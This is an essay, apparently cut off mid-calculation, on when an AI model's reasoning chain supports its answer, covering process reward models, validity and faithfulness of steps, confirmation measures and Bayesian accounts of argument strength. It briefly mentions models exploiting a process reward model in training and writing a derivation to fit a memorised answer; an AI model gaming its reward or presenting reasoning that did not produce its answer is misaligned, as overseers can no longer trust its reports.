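# What It Means for a Reasoning Chain to Support Its Conclusion

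## What could it mean for a model's reasoning to support its answer?

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text already there. Current models usually write out some working before they answer a problem in arithmetic or physics. This working is the model's reasoning chain (also called a chain of thought, a rationale or a trace), and the lines or sentences in it are its steps. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, distinguish the query (the question and any documents that come with it), the chain and the answer.

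A written reasoning chain looks like an argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, an argument consists of premises, a conclusion and an inference from the premises to the conclusion. A good argument has premises that are true, or at least acceptable, and a conclusion that follows from them. A chain's starting premises are whatever it uses without deriving, such as the figures in the question, a sentence in a document or a fact the model learned in training. Most steps in a long chain are both conclusions from earlier steps and premises for later ones.

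### Grading the answer and grading the steps

The easiest way to grade a model is to look only at its answer. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training raises the probability of the kinds of attempt that earned a reward. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as $R_{\text{out}}(x, y)$, which equals 1 if a checking program accepts the output $y$ for the question $x$, and 0 otherwise. Such rewards are easy to compute wherever an automatic check exists, but a single number for the whole attempt doesn't show which step made it succeed or fail.

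A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design in which the PRM takes the question and the steps so far and returns a number $r_t$ between 0 and 1 for step $t$. It learns from steps labelled by people, by a formal verification tool, or by a search procedure that tries out ways of continuing a partial solution. Developers use the scores to choose among candidate solutions, steer a search, or reward a model in training. But a PRM is itself a learned model, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that it can be biased or badly calibrated, and that a model in training can learn to exploit it.

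Grading the chain is useful for more than better training. A model may answer a test item correctly because it has memorised it, and accuracy figures cannot show whether it worked the problem out. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) adds that people use chains for debugging and teaching, and that software agents act on them, so one wrong step can do damage later even if the final answer is right. When nobody knows the answer yet, the chain may be all a reader has to judge the model's answer by.

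### One sum, three chains

A shop sold 60 tickets, with twice as many adult tickets as child tickets. How many child tickets did it sell? The answer is 20, and the three reasoning chains below all reach it.

- *The derivation.* Let c be the number of child tickets. Then there were 2c adult tickets. Together that makes 3c = 60, so c = 20.
- *The cancelling chain.* There were twice as many adult as child tickets, so one ticket in four was a child ticket. A quarter of 60 is 20. So there were 20 child tickets.
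- *The bare assertion.* We need the number of child tickets. The shop sold 20 child tickets. So the answer is 20.

The cancelling chain contains two mistakes. It uses a quarter as the share of child tickets when the share is a third, and it calculates a quarter of 60 as 20 when it is 15. The second mistake offsets the first, so the chain still reaches the correct answer of 20.

We can ask four questions about each chain. Is the answer true? Do the steps give a good reason to believe it? Did the steps produce it? Did writing the steps help the model reach it?

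The answer is correct in all three cases, so each earns the full outcome reward, but only the derivation justifies the answer. Someone who did not know the answer could check the derivation line by line and gain a reason to believe it is 20. Checking the cancelling chain would remove any reason it seemed to give, and the bare assertion contains no reasoning to check.

The text can't show whether the steps produced the answer. A model that had seen this sum in training might recall 20 and write the derivation around it, and the cancelling chain, though flawed, may be exactly the route the model took. The question barely applies to the bare assertion. Its last line may well copy the line before it, but the process that produced 20 had already finished by then. The text also can't show whether writing the steps helped. Finding out would require comparing how often the model gets such sums right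 when it writes steps first with how often it does when it answers straight away. These two questions remain open for all three chains, so on the text alone the derivation passes two of the four tests and the other two chains pass one each.

### How far the four questions come apart in practice

Real models do reach right answers through wrong steps. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters gave correct answers whose reasoning fell below the study's quality threshold in 50% to 69% of cases. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a figure of 51.8% for invalid chains with correct answers on a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. In *GRACE* (2026), 49.5% of chains with at least one step inconsistent with the text supplied to the model still ended in the correct answer. Some of these models had relied on a remembered fact that happened to match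 the answer key, and others had corrected themselves later in the chain.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, give a reason to doubt that about half of all correct answers lack support. They collected 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions from three leading models of the time, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A pair of debating language models looked for the first false step in every solution, physicists independently did the same for 174 of them, and the lead author settled the disagreements. The answer was correct in 154 solutions, and 24 of those contained an error. In 22 of the 24, the error left the argument for the answer intact. Eight of these errors were in a line of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in numbers or algebra too small to change the result.

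That left two correct answers without a valid argument. In one, the question was whether a bridge mute raises or lowers a violin's resonance frequency. The model argued that an amplitude decreases and answered "down", which was correct because the added mass also lowers the frequency. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the small-model study used different tasks and a different threshold. But 24 chains here contained a false step and only 2 failed to support their answer, so the first count is clearly a poor substitute for the second.

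Writing out steps can also help a model even when the steps don't justify its answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. A model trained only on mazes and their solutions solved 10.0% of the test mazes. A second model, also trained on written records of a standard search algorithm working through each maze, solved 79.9%. For a third model, the researchers shuffled these records so that each maze was paired with the record for an unrelated one. It solved 83.3%, but none of its correct solutions came with a valid record of a search through the maze being solved.

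These models had about 380 million parameters and were tested on one artificial task, although Valmeekam and colleagues found similar results when they fine-tuned a pretrained model with 8 billion. The result shows that a gain in accuracy from writing steps is not evidence that the steps support the answer, but it does not show that a large model's reasoning in English contributes nothing to its answers. In one model, further training with reinforcement learning raised the share of mazes solved, among the type it had trained on, from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct solutions with valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

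Nwadike and colleagues distinguish warranting an answer from producing it, using the terms validity and faithfulness. A chain is valid, in their usage, when its steps are correct by the rules of the subject and consistent with each other and with the conclusion. It is faithful when it reflects the information that the model relied on to reach the answer. They argue that these properties are distinct, and the ticket chains illustrate why. A model may rely on exactly the steps it writes even though they are wrong, as may have happened in the cancelling chain. It may also write correct steps but get the answer another way, for instance by remembering the answer 20 and writing a derivation to fit. Since either property can occur without the other, evidence for one is not evidence for the other. One can check validity by redoing the arithmetic or running a proof checker, and faithfulness by, for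 instance, altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes. Nwadike and colleagues hold that validity bears more directly on claims that a model can reason.

They propose two measures of it, the average share of steps that pass a check and the share of chains in which every step passes. Only the last of the cancelling chain's three steps follows from what precedes it, so the chain scores one third on the first measure and zero on the second. The second measure would also give zero to the 22 physics solutions whose arguments still held despite their errors, because it penalizes any mistake, even one that leaves the support for the answer intact.

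### Four criteria for a step

Lee and Hockenmaier found the vocabulary of this field in disorder and sorted the existing criteria under four headings.

Groundedness is a matter of whether a step is true to the query. "The shop sold 90 tickets" fails, because the question gives 60.

Validity concerns the inference. "Twice as many adult as child tickets, so one in four was a child ticket" is invalid because the premise implies one in three. The survey records two readings of validity. On the first, a step is valid if earlier steps entail it, or at least do not contradict it; on the second, it is valid if it is correct. The step from "one in four was a child ticket" to "so there were 15" is valid only on the first reading, because it follows but is false. Here, as in logic, a step is valid if it follows from the steps and premises it relies on, whether or not these are true.

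The survey uses a wrong date to illustrate the difference between groundedness and validity. The step "Einstein died in 1965" is ungrounded if the query gives the year as 1955, and invalid if earlier steps give his birth year as 1879 and his age at death as 76.

Coherence requires earlier steps to introduce what a later step relies on. "Now divide 60 by 3" fails if no earlier step explains where the 3 comes from, even though the step is right and anyone could work it out. How much a chain may leave out is partly a matter of taste. Lee and Hockenmaier mention two groups of annotators who disagreed over whether a chain had to state that a part of something is present in that thing.

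Utility is whether a step contributes to reaching the correct answer. "60 is an even number" is grounded and valid but doesn't help reach the answer, 20. Some researchers measure utility as progress along a known solution, and others as the chance of reaching the correct answer from that step onward. The bare assertion "the shop sold 20 child tickets" scores very high on the second measure, since almost any continuation of it will end in 20.

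Of these criteria, groundedness and validity together come closest to addressing warrant. Utility concerns progress towards the correct answer, and coherence concerns whether the text gives readers what they need to follow it. None of the four establishes whether the steps produced the answer. The word "faithfulness" obscures this because, according to the survey, some authors use it for a chain's consistency with the query and earlier steps, and others for its match with the model's internal process. PRMs have a similar ambiguity. Some are trained on validity labels and others on utility labels, and according to Lee and Hockenmaier, recent work does not explicitly distinguish the two.

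Many scores then blend the criteria. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model mark chains from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality, following the survey's scheme, and averaged the marks. On the chains that each model was most confident in, two models with an identical 63.6% accuracy on a mathematics benchmark differed by 16.5 points on a 100-point scale. The score seems to measure something that accuracy misses, but it is hard to say what. The judge was shown the correct answer. The marking scheme defined "faithfulness" as internal consistency without hidden shortcuts, which is partly about warrant and partly about what produced the answer. The marks for faithfulness, coherence and utility had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with one another. Across all chains, the blended score barely correlated with a PRM's scores (0.15).

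### Inferential warrant

Inferential warrant is one name for the property that matters when deciding whether to believe an answer because of its reasoning chain. A chain gives its conclusion inferential warrant when its premises are acceptable, its steps support the conclusion at the stated strength, and there are no known defeaters. A conclusion stated with "probably" needs less support than one stated with "must". A defeater is information that, once known, removes or weakens the support the premises gave.

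The definition resembles a set of criteria from informal logic, the study of everyday argument. In their textbook *Logical Self-Defense*, Johnson and Blair proposed that the reasons in a good argument are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Some thirty years later, in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, Blair observed that the three criteria had been widely adopted and that each had drawn criticism, and he kept them only in much-modified roles. Every clause of the definition above can also be disputed.

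An acceptable premise might have to be true, or it might be enough to have good reason to believe it. A case that Harman discusses in *Inference to the Best Explanation* shows the difference. Nogot gives Mary evidence that he owns a Ford, and she infers that one of her friends owns a Ford. Her conclusion is justified, but it is true only because another friend, Havit, owns one. Harman denies that she knows it. Her reasoning still has warrant under the definition, so warranted reasoning can reach a true answer without giving knowledge.

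If good reasons are enough, those reasons need support too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* describes the resulting regress. Foundationalists stop it with basic beliefs that need no support from other beliefs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains. The regress hardly matters in the tickets example because the question supplies the premises, but it matters a good deal when a model draws its premises from memory.

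Systems of informal logic differ over whether a chain's steps must deductively prove its conclusion or can also support it through weaker kinds of inference. Those who measure support by probability differ over whether it depends on how probable the conclusion ends up (firmness) or how much the evidence changed its probability (relevance). Another dispute is whether the reasoner must also be justified in believing that the premises make the conclusion probable. An older version of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article argues for this requirement with an example from palmistry, in which someone predicts Fred's early death from a short line on his palm. Even if the line is short, the prediction would not be justified without some reason to connect palm lines with length of life.

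Critics reply that the demand leads to the regress in Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts an argument's premises but will not draw the conclusion until Achilles adds another premise, that if those premises are true then so is the conclusion. It then asks for a further premise linking the enlarged set to the conclusion, and so on without end. Fumerton, in *What the Internalist Should Say to the Tortoise*, looks for a way to keep demanding conditions on justified belief without causing this regress. The definition of warrant is less demanding. It requires that the steps in fact support the conclusion, but not that the chain include a further premise saying that they do.

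The clause about defeat raises the question of who has to know about the defeater. The derivation implicitly assumes that every ticket was either an adult or a child ticket. If six of the 60 were senior tickets, 54 remain, and the shop sold 18 child tickets. Someone who knows about the senior tickets cannot rely on the derivation, but someone who has only the question can. Johnson would require an argument meant to convince to also answer the reasonable objections of people who disagree. By that standard, the derivation might need a line ruling out a third kind of ticket. The definition doesn't require that line as long as nobody has reason to think there was such a ticket.

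## How is the strength of evidential support measured?

The derivation in the ticket sum rules out every answer except 20, if its premises are true. Most reasoning supports its conclusion less completely, but a chain can still give inferential warrant if it states its conclusion with matching caution. To judge whether the caution matches the support, we need a way to measure how strong the support is.

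Confirmation theory, the part of philosophy that studies how evidence bears on hypotheses, has several measures of support, most of which use probabilities. A probability here is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. The prior, $P(H)$, is the probability of a hypothesis $H$ given background knowledge alone. The posterior, $P(H \mid E)$, is its probability once we add the evidence $E$.

### Firmness and relevance

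Suppose that 1% of a population has a certain disease. A test detects 90% of cases, but it also comes out positive for 9% of healthy people. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and 90 of them test positive. The other 9,900 are healthy, and 891 of them test positive too. That makes 981 positive results, of which 90 belong to people with the disease:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{90}{981} \approx 0.092$$

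A positive result makes the disease about nine times as probable as before, but someone who tests positive is still about ten times as likely to be healthy as ill.

Whether the positive test result supports the diagnosis depends on what "supports" means. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished two meanings in *Logical Foundations of Probability*. Firmness is the final probability of the conclusion, $P(H \mid E)$. In this sense, evidence supports a conclusion if the final probability passes some threshold, often one half, so the result does not support the diagnosis. Relevance is the change from $P(H)$ to $P(H \mid E)$. In this sense, any increase counts as support, so the result does support the diagnosis, because it raises the probability of disease from 0.01 to 0.09. Evidence can also count against a conclusion that remains firm. The same result lowers the probability that the person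 is healthy from 0.99 to 0.91, which is still well above one half.

Carnap used the distinction to explain a failure in earlier work by Carl Hempel. As Hájek and Joyce recount in *Confirmation*, Hempel had listed several conditions on confirmation that each look right: evidence confirms whatever it entails; evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms whatever that hypothesis entails; and evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms any stronger hypothesis that entails it. Together, these conditions let anything confirm anything. "It is raining" entails itself, so it confirms itself. It therefore also confirms the stronger claim "It is raining and the moon is made of cheese", which entails it. But the stronger claim also entails that the moon is made of cheese, so "it is raining" confirms that too. Carnap thought Hempel had mixed up firmness and relevance. A high final probability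 carries over to anything the hypothesis entails, since a consequence is at least as probable as the claim it follows from, but it doesn't carry over to stronger claims.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013; 2025 revision) retells a case from the psychologist Robyn Dawes that shows how using firmness alone can mislead people. A father is suspected of abusing his child. A psychiatrist takes it to confirm guilt if the child reports abuse, and also if the child reports none, on the theory that violence has frightened the child into denial. Both judgments can be correct in the sense of firmness, because the probability of guilt could be above one half either way. Only one can be correct in the sense of relevance, because if a report of abuse would raise the probability of guilt, the absence of a report must lower it.

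Relevance also allows one piece of evidence to support several rival hypotheses. If antibiotics fail to cure an infection, the failure counts in favour of each virus that might have caused it. None of these diagnoses has to become more likely than not, and two incompatible diagnoses cannot both have a probability above one half.

Warrant for a model's answer involves both notions. Someone deciding whether to believe the answer needs its final probability to be high enough, which is a matter of firmness. But if the answer already had a probability of 0.95 before the model wrote anything, and the chain consists of true but irrelevant remarks, the answer is still firm even though the chain has contributed nothing to its support.

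### Four ways to measure a change in probability

Measuring firmness is simple, because it is just the final probability or some quantity that rises with it. Relevance can be measured in several ways that disagree. Four have received the most attention:

$$D = P(H \mid E) - P(H)$$

$$R = \log \frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(H)}$$

$$L = \log \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

$$Z = \frac{P(H \mid E) - P(H)}{1 - P(H)} \quad \text{if } E \text{ raises the probability of } H$$

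D is the difference between the posterior and the prior. R is the logarithm of their ratio. L, the log likelihood ratio, compares the probability of the evidence if $H$ is true with its probability if $H$ is false ($\neg H$ means "not $H$"). It equals the logarithm of the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds on $H$. Z, the relative distance measure, is the share of the gap between the prior and certainty that the evidence closes. If the evidence lowers the probability of $H$, the denominator of Z becomes $P(H)$, and Z measures the share of the distance down to zero.

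The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out theorems that derive each of these formulas from two shared assumptions and a further condition, different for each formula, on what support should be like. The first assumption is that the score depends only on the probabilities of $H$, of $E$ and of both together. The second is that, for any one hypothesis, evidence that leaves it more probable scores higher.

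- *D.* Take two hypotheses that cannot both be true, such as two rival diagnoses. The evidence supports "one or the other" more than it supports the first alone exactly when it makes the second more probable.
- *R.* The same evidence gives more support to whichever hypothesis made that evidence more probable. Statisticians and philosophers call this the law of likelihood.
- *L.* If two pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both when $H$ is true and when it is false, then learning one doesn't change how much the other supports $H$.
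- *Z.* Support behaves like a partial version of logical entailment. "$E$ entails $H$" is equivalent to "not $H$ entails not $E$", so where $E$ supports $H$, the support must be the same in both directions. Refutation is mutual, so where $E$ counts against $H$, $H$ must count against $E$ to the same degree.

Each condition fixes only how a measure ranks cases, so any other formula that gives the same ranking also satisfies it. For D, R and L, the exact formula follows if we also require the support from two pieces of evidence to equal the support from the first plus the further support from the second. Given the two fixed assumptions, no two of the conditions for D, R and L can both hold.

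To illustrate the condition for L, suppose the patient also tests positive on a second test of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first one's. The probability of disease rises from 0.092 to 0.503. L gives each result a score of 1 (using base-10 logarithms) because each multiplies the odds of disease by ten. D gives the first result 0.08 and the second 0.41, although the tests are equally good. L would therefore suit someone who wants to rate the test, while D would suit someone who wants to know how much each result changed the probability of disease.

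The measures can also rank two cases in opposite orders. Suppose one piece of evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9, and another raises the probability of a different hypothesis from 0.01 to 0.1. The table gives the scores for these two cases, the first positive test, and two conclusive arguments, one for a claim that started at 0.5 and the other for a claim that started at 0.99.

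| Measure | Positive test (0.01 to 0.092) | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Proof from 0.5 | Proof from 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| R | 0.96 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.004 |
| L | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.04 | infinite | infinite |
| Z | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |

D and Z rank the move from 0.5 to 0.9 above the move from 0.01 to 0.1 because the increase in probability is larger. R and L reverse that order. The margin is wide for R, since the probability grows tenfold from 0.01 to 0.1 but less than twofold from 0.5 to 0.9. It is narrow for L, since the odds grow by a factor of 11 in the first case (from 1:99 to 1:9) and 9 in the second (from 1:1 to 9:1).

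The last two columns matter most for reasoning chains that aim at proof. If the evidence entails the conclusion, it can't be true while the conclusion is false, so $P(E \mid \neg H)$ is zero and L is infinite. Z is exactly 1, because the evidence raises the conclusion's probability all the way to 1. Both measures therefore give every conclusive argument the maximum score. Scores under D and R depend on how probable the conclusion already was. D gives a conclusive argument only 0.01 if the claim started at 0.99, which is less than it gave the positive test that left the disease improbable. A reader using D to grade the ticket derivation would have given it a lower score just because they already suspected the answer was 20. Some graders of model reasoning score steps by this kind of change in probability.

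### One right measure or several?

Philosophers who defend a single measure usually argue from test cases, or from conditions that they think any good measure must meet. Among those the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, Huber has argued for D, Crupi and Tentori for Z, and Park, Pruss and Vassend for L. Milne once argued that R was the one true measure, but few philosophers now defend it, and the disease test illustrates two problems with it. On R, the positive result scores 0.96 as support for "ill" but only −0.04 as evidence against "healthy", although each claim is the negation of the other. D, L and Z always give equal and opposite scores to a claim and its negation. R also gives the positive result the same score for "this patient has the disease" as for "this patient has the disease and a birthday on a Tuesday", whereas the other three give a lower score for the longer claim.

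An example from George Schlesinger counts against D. Engineers think a type of aircraft has a one in a billion chance of crashing on any flight, until an inspection finds a flaw that raises their estimate to one in a hundred. Soldiers on a glider mission expect a 26% chance of dying, and then bad weather raises it to 27%. The inspection seems far stronger evidence for a crash than the weather is for a death, but D gives the two almost the same score, with the weather's slightly higher. Roche's *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure* explains that Zalabardo used this case in arguing that L alone is adequate.

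*Measuring Confirmation* (Christensen 1999) compares the same aircraft and glider numbers with a pair that supports the opposite conclusion. Evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 seems much weaker than evidence that raises one from 0.1 to 0.9. D gives this result, but R does not, because the first change is tenfold and the second is ninefold. L fits the intuitions about both pairs. It ranks the aircraft inspection far above the glider weather, and it ranks the change from 0.1 to 0.9, which multiplies the odds by 81, well above the change from 0.0001 to 0.001, which multiplies them by about 10.

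But L also has awkward cases. Glass and McCartney, who defend it, describe one in which evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 2/3 to 76/77, and other evidence raises that of another from 1/10 to 19/25. The second increase looks larger, as the aircraft's did, but the likelihood ratio is 38 for the first and 28.5 for the second. They argue that if support is a generalization of entailment, evidence that makes a fairly probable hypothesis almost certain deserves a high score. Roche replies that they also describe support as an increase in probability. He sets out four ways of making that idea precise and argues that L is inadequate on every one. The two sides disagree about whether a measure should record how close the evidence comes to proving the conclusion or how much more probable it makes the conclusion.

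Pluralists think that both questions are good ones and that each needs its own measure. Hájek and Joyce describe a town of 990 Baptists, 2 Catholics and 8 Buddhists, from which someone picks Ellen at random. Learning that Ellen is a Baptist would make it certain that she isn't a Buddhist, and so would learning that she is a Catholic. D, R, L and Z therefore give the two facts equal scores as evidence that she isn't a Buddhist. Another way to measure support is to compare the probability that she isn't a Buddhist if the fact is true with the probability if the fact is false. If she is not a Baptist, the probability drops to 0.2, but if she is not a Catholic, it stays at about 0.99. By this standard, her being a Baptist is much better evidence. Joyce thinks the two results don't conflict, because D, R, L and Z measure how far a new fact would move the total evidence, while the comparison measures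 how much the total evidence depends on that fact.

Christensen studies the same comparison, but because D falls to zero as evidence becomes certain. He doubts that the everyday idea of support is precise enough to settle the choice, and compares it with financial support for a political candidate. We could measure an interest group's support by the dollars it gave, by its share of the candidate's funds, or by whether the candidate could have managed without it. The question "How much support did the group give?" doesn't specify which measure to use.

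The pluralists seem to have the stronger case. Each measure follows from a condition that is reasonable for some purpose, and readers' judgments about the test cases mostly reflect which purpose they had in mind. The purpose still limits the choice of measure. A measure meant to rate valid arguments as the strongest has to be L or Z, or another measure that behaves like them at the top of the scale.

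D, R, L and Z always agree on whether evidence counts for or against a hypothesis. They also agree on which of two pieces of evidence supports the same hypothesis more if the prior is the same, because all four then rise with the final probability. So they rank two chains for the same answer in the same order, given the same prior. They can disagree when someone compares chains for different answers or averages scores over a set of questions.

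### How strong is an everyday argument?

Psychologists have applied the same tools to arguments in ordinary language. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) proposes that an argument's premises are evidence for its conclusion, and that its strength depends on the audience's prior confidence in the conclusion, the probability of the evidence, and how much more likely the evidence would be if the conclusion were true. On a Bayesian account like this one, people should revise their degrees of confidence by the rules of probability. The account distinguishes how confident the audience ends up (firmness) from how much the argument changed their confidence (relevance).

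The account's main success has been with fallacies, the forms of argument that textbooks list as mistakes. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is a standard example of the argument from ignorance. But "this drug is not toxic, because no toxic effects appeared in tests" has much the same form, and doctors rely on such arguments. Hahn and Oaksford attribute the difference to the quality of the test. Suppose a drug has a 0.5 probability of being toxic, and a trial detects 70% of toxic drugs and correctly clears 90% of safe ones. A toxic effect in the trial raises the probability of toxicity to 0.875. The absence of one raises the probability of safety to 0.75, so the negative argument is weaker but still decent. The ghost argument is very weak because we have no test that would reliably detect ghosts, and little reason to think ghosts exist before testing.

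The same analysis applies to circular arguments. Someone who cites the Bible as proof that God exists, reasoning that it is God's word, assumes the conclusion. So does a physicist who infers from 3 cm tracks in a cloud chamber that electrons exist, reasoning that electrons leave such tracks. But seeing the tracks can raise the probability that electrons exist, as long as the tracks would be less likely without electrons. On this analysis, the biblical argument is weaker because the Bible's contents have many other plausible explanations.

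Hahn and Oaksford point out that a bare restatement, such as "God exists, because God exists", is deductively valid but changes nobody's mind, which makes it as poor as an argument can be. The four measures alone don't show how poor it is. Assuming the premise makes the conclusion certain, so the argument scores the maximum on L and Z. It fails because the premise starts out exactly as doubtful as the conclusion and the argument offers no reason to accept the premise. The bare assertion about the tickets has the same defect. To detect it, we have to check whether the audience has grounds for the premises, as well as measure how well the premises support the conclusion.

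Experiments suggest that people respond to the factors in the account. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, gave 73 people short dialogues on topics such as whether privatizing public transport is beneficial. In each dialogue, one speaker tried to convince another, and participants rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be afterwards. Arguments with a reliable source averaged 5.58, and those with an unreliable source averaged 3.21. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27. The average was 4.47 when the listener began "fairly convinced" and 4.32 when the listener only "sort of believed" the claim. All three differences were statistically significant, but only the effect of source reliability was large.

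In a second experiment, 72 people rated arguments based on what was missing from a library catalogue, a railway timetable, newspaper archives or hospital notes. Some of these arguments, like the ghost argument, drew a positive conclusion from the absence of a denial. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a staff picnic whose organizer reports that Smith hasn't said he is not coming. This tells us almost nothing if nobody has replied yet, but if everyone has replied, Smith is coming. Arguments from the absence of a denial averaged 3.36, well above zero. Inferring that a book was on the library shelf because the catalogue did not list it as absent scored 6.16, while inferring that it was not on the shelf because the catalogue did not list it as present scored only 4.0.

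These results show that people don't reject all arguments from ignorance, and that an argument's strength doesn't depend only on its form. They are weaker evidence for the Bayesian account, since almost any theory would predict that people trust a reliable source more. The Bayesian account makes the more specific prediction that the effects of content and source multiply, so the gap between good and bad evidence widens as the source becomes more trustworthy. Hahn, Harris and Corner found a multiplicative relation of this kind in two studies.

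### The missing numbers

A common objection is that the account requires probabilities people don't have. Before hearing an argument about public transport, few people could state how probable they find its conclusion, let alone how probable each premise would be if the conclusion were false. The argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Robert Ennis have both complained that such figures require more precision than most cases allow.

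Hahn and Oaksford answer that a probability strictly between 0 and 1 expresses uncertainty and need not be exact. One can use intervals or five rough values, from 0.1 for "very unlikely" to 0.9 for "almost certain". One can also vary the numbers and see whether the verdict changes. In the disease test, a positive result raises a prior of 1% to 9%, a prior of 10% to 53%, and a prior of 50% to 91%. Anyone who can't choose between those priors can't say whether the patient is probably ill, but the test multiplies the odds of illness by ten whichever of them is right.

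Complete ignorance raises a harder problem. An urn holds white and coloured balls in unknown proportions, and half of the coloured ones are red and half blue. If we know nothing else, we might give "white" and "coloured" equal probability, which makes the probability of white one half, or we might give white, red and blue equal probability, which makes it one third. We have no reason to prefer either description. Hahn and Oaksford accept this, but reply that nobody can be neutral about every question at once, because an opinion on one question commits us to opinions on others. They add that the starting probability matters less as we draw more balls from the urn.

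That last reply works where evidence accumulates, but a reader of a single argument or reasoning chain has no further evidence to use. Hahn and Oaksford grant that priors will then make a difference, and they think this is as it should be, because people who start from different opinions can reasonably end up with different ones. Such people can still agree about which argument is stronger, as long as they agree on the likelihood ratios. The reply therefore defends L better than it defends firmness. But L still requires a value for $P(E \mid \neg H)$. A trial can supply one for a medical test, but no trial exists for an argument about privatization, so the estimate may be as much of a guess as the prior.

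### Strength from a rule

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin replaced premises and conclusion with a longer list of parts, which Dstl's *The Toulmin pattern* summarizes. The data are the facts that someone appeals to, and the claim is what they argue for. The warrant is a rule that makes it reasonable to go from data of that sort to claims of that sort. (This differs from inferential warrant, which is what a whole chain gives its conclusion.) Backing gives the warrant its authority, and a rebuttal is a circumstance in which we would have to set the warrant aside. A qualifier, such as "probably" or "presumably", marks how strongly the data support the claim, given the warrant. On this view, data have no fixed strength of their own, because how strongly they support a claim depends on the warrant that connects them.

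In *Evaluating Inferences*, Pinto (2006) develops the idea with an example from his own shopping. His wife likes sweet Cortland apples, and she taught him to choose ones with a fair amount of red in the skin. The rule works for Cortlands but not for every kind of apple. She doesn't know what share of red Cortlands are sweet, only that the rule has worked in the shops she uses. She relies on it when buying apples, but she tastes a slice from each apple before serving the rest to guests.

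Pinto builds this into a general form for rules of inference. If someone can reasonably hold one attitude to "this is F", then, without evidence to the contrary, they can reasonably hold another attitude to "this is G". The attitudes come in grades, such as being certain, presuming, expecting and suspecting. Under the apple rule, a shopper who is certain that the skin is red can reasonably expect, but not be certain, that the apple is sweet. Strength is therefore measured by the attitude the rule permits, and nobody has to assign a number to it.

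Pinto holds that a good rule is a reliable one. A rule's reliability is the objective likelihood that people who follow it, in the circumstances where they typically rely on it, will arrive at an attitude that serves their purposes. Expecting sunshine may serve a person's purposes even if it rains, provided they also planned for rain. Unlike D, R, L and Z, reliability therefore depends partly on what people use the rule for. Pinto denies that this makes reliability subjective, because how often a rule serves a given purpose is a matter of fact.

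This approach avoids asking for the prior probability that a particular apple is sweet, but the phrase "typical circumstances" brings in similar information. A clinic that sees the general population could reasonably adopt the rule "from a positive result, suspect the disease", but not "from a positive result, presume the disease", since about ten out of eleven such presumptions would be false. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, a positive result on the same test would be right about ten times out of eleven, and presuming would be reasonable for many purposes. The test's likelihood ratio is the same in both clinics, but the prior, which is the disease rate in the population each clinic sees, is different.

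## How can a proof give support if logic already settles the answer?

Most of the reasoning chains that people grade are solutions to mathematical problems. The measures D, R, L and Z do not apply to these without modification, because by a theorem of probability, if A entails B, then B is at least as probable as A. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply this theorem to the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, this is a mathematical truth, and "1 + 1 = 2" entails every mathematical truth. A reasoner who obeys the axioms of probability must then be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

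A logically omniscient reasoner gains nothing from a proof. The conclusion has probability 1 both before and after it, so D and R are zero. Z is undefined because there is no gap between the prior probability and 1. L is also undefined, because it needs the probability of the evidence if the conclusion is false, and the conclusion cannot be false. L and Z give a conclusive argument their maximum score only if it adds premises the audience did not already have. In the ticket sum, the question supplies the premises, which already make 20 certain for an omniscient reader, so the derivation adds only working that such a reader doesn't need.

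Human readers need a proof even when logic already settles the answer. Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, remarks that not knowing the least prime above one million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. An account of what proofs do therefore has to cover bounded reasoners, who have limited computation and do not already know every consequence of what they know.

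### Is 8051 prime?

A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Someone who wonders whether 8051 is prime could start from how common primes are at that size. The prime number theorem implies that a number near N has roughly a 1/ln N chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln 8051 is about 9, the starting probability is about 0.11.

Some quick checks change this figure. The number is odd, its digits add up to 14 (so 3 does not divide it), and it does not end in 0 or 5. Only 4 numbers in 15 pass all three checks, but every prime above 5 passes them, so Bayes's theorem gives

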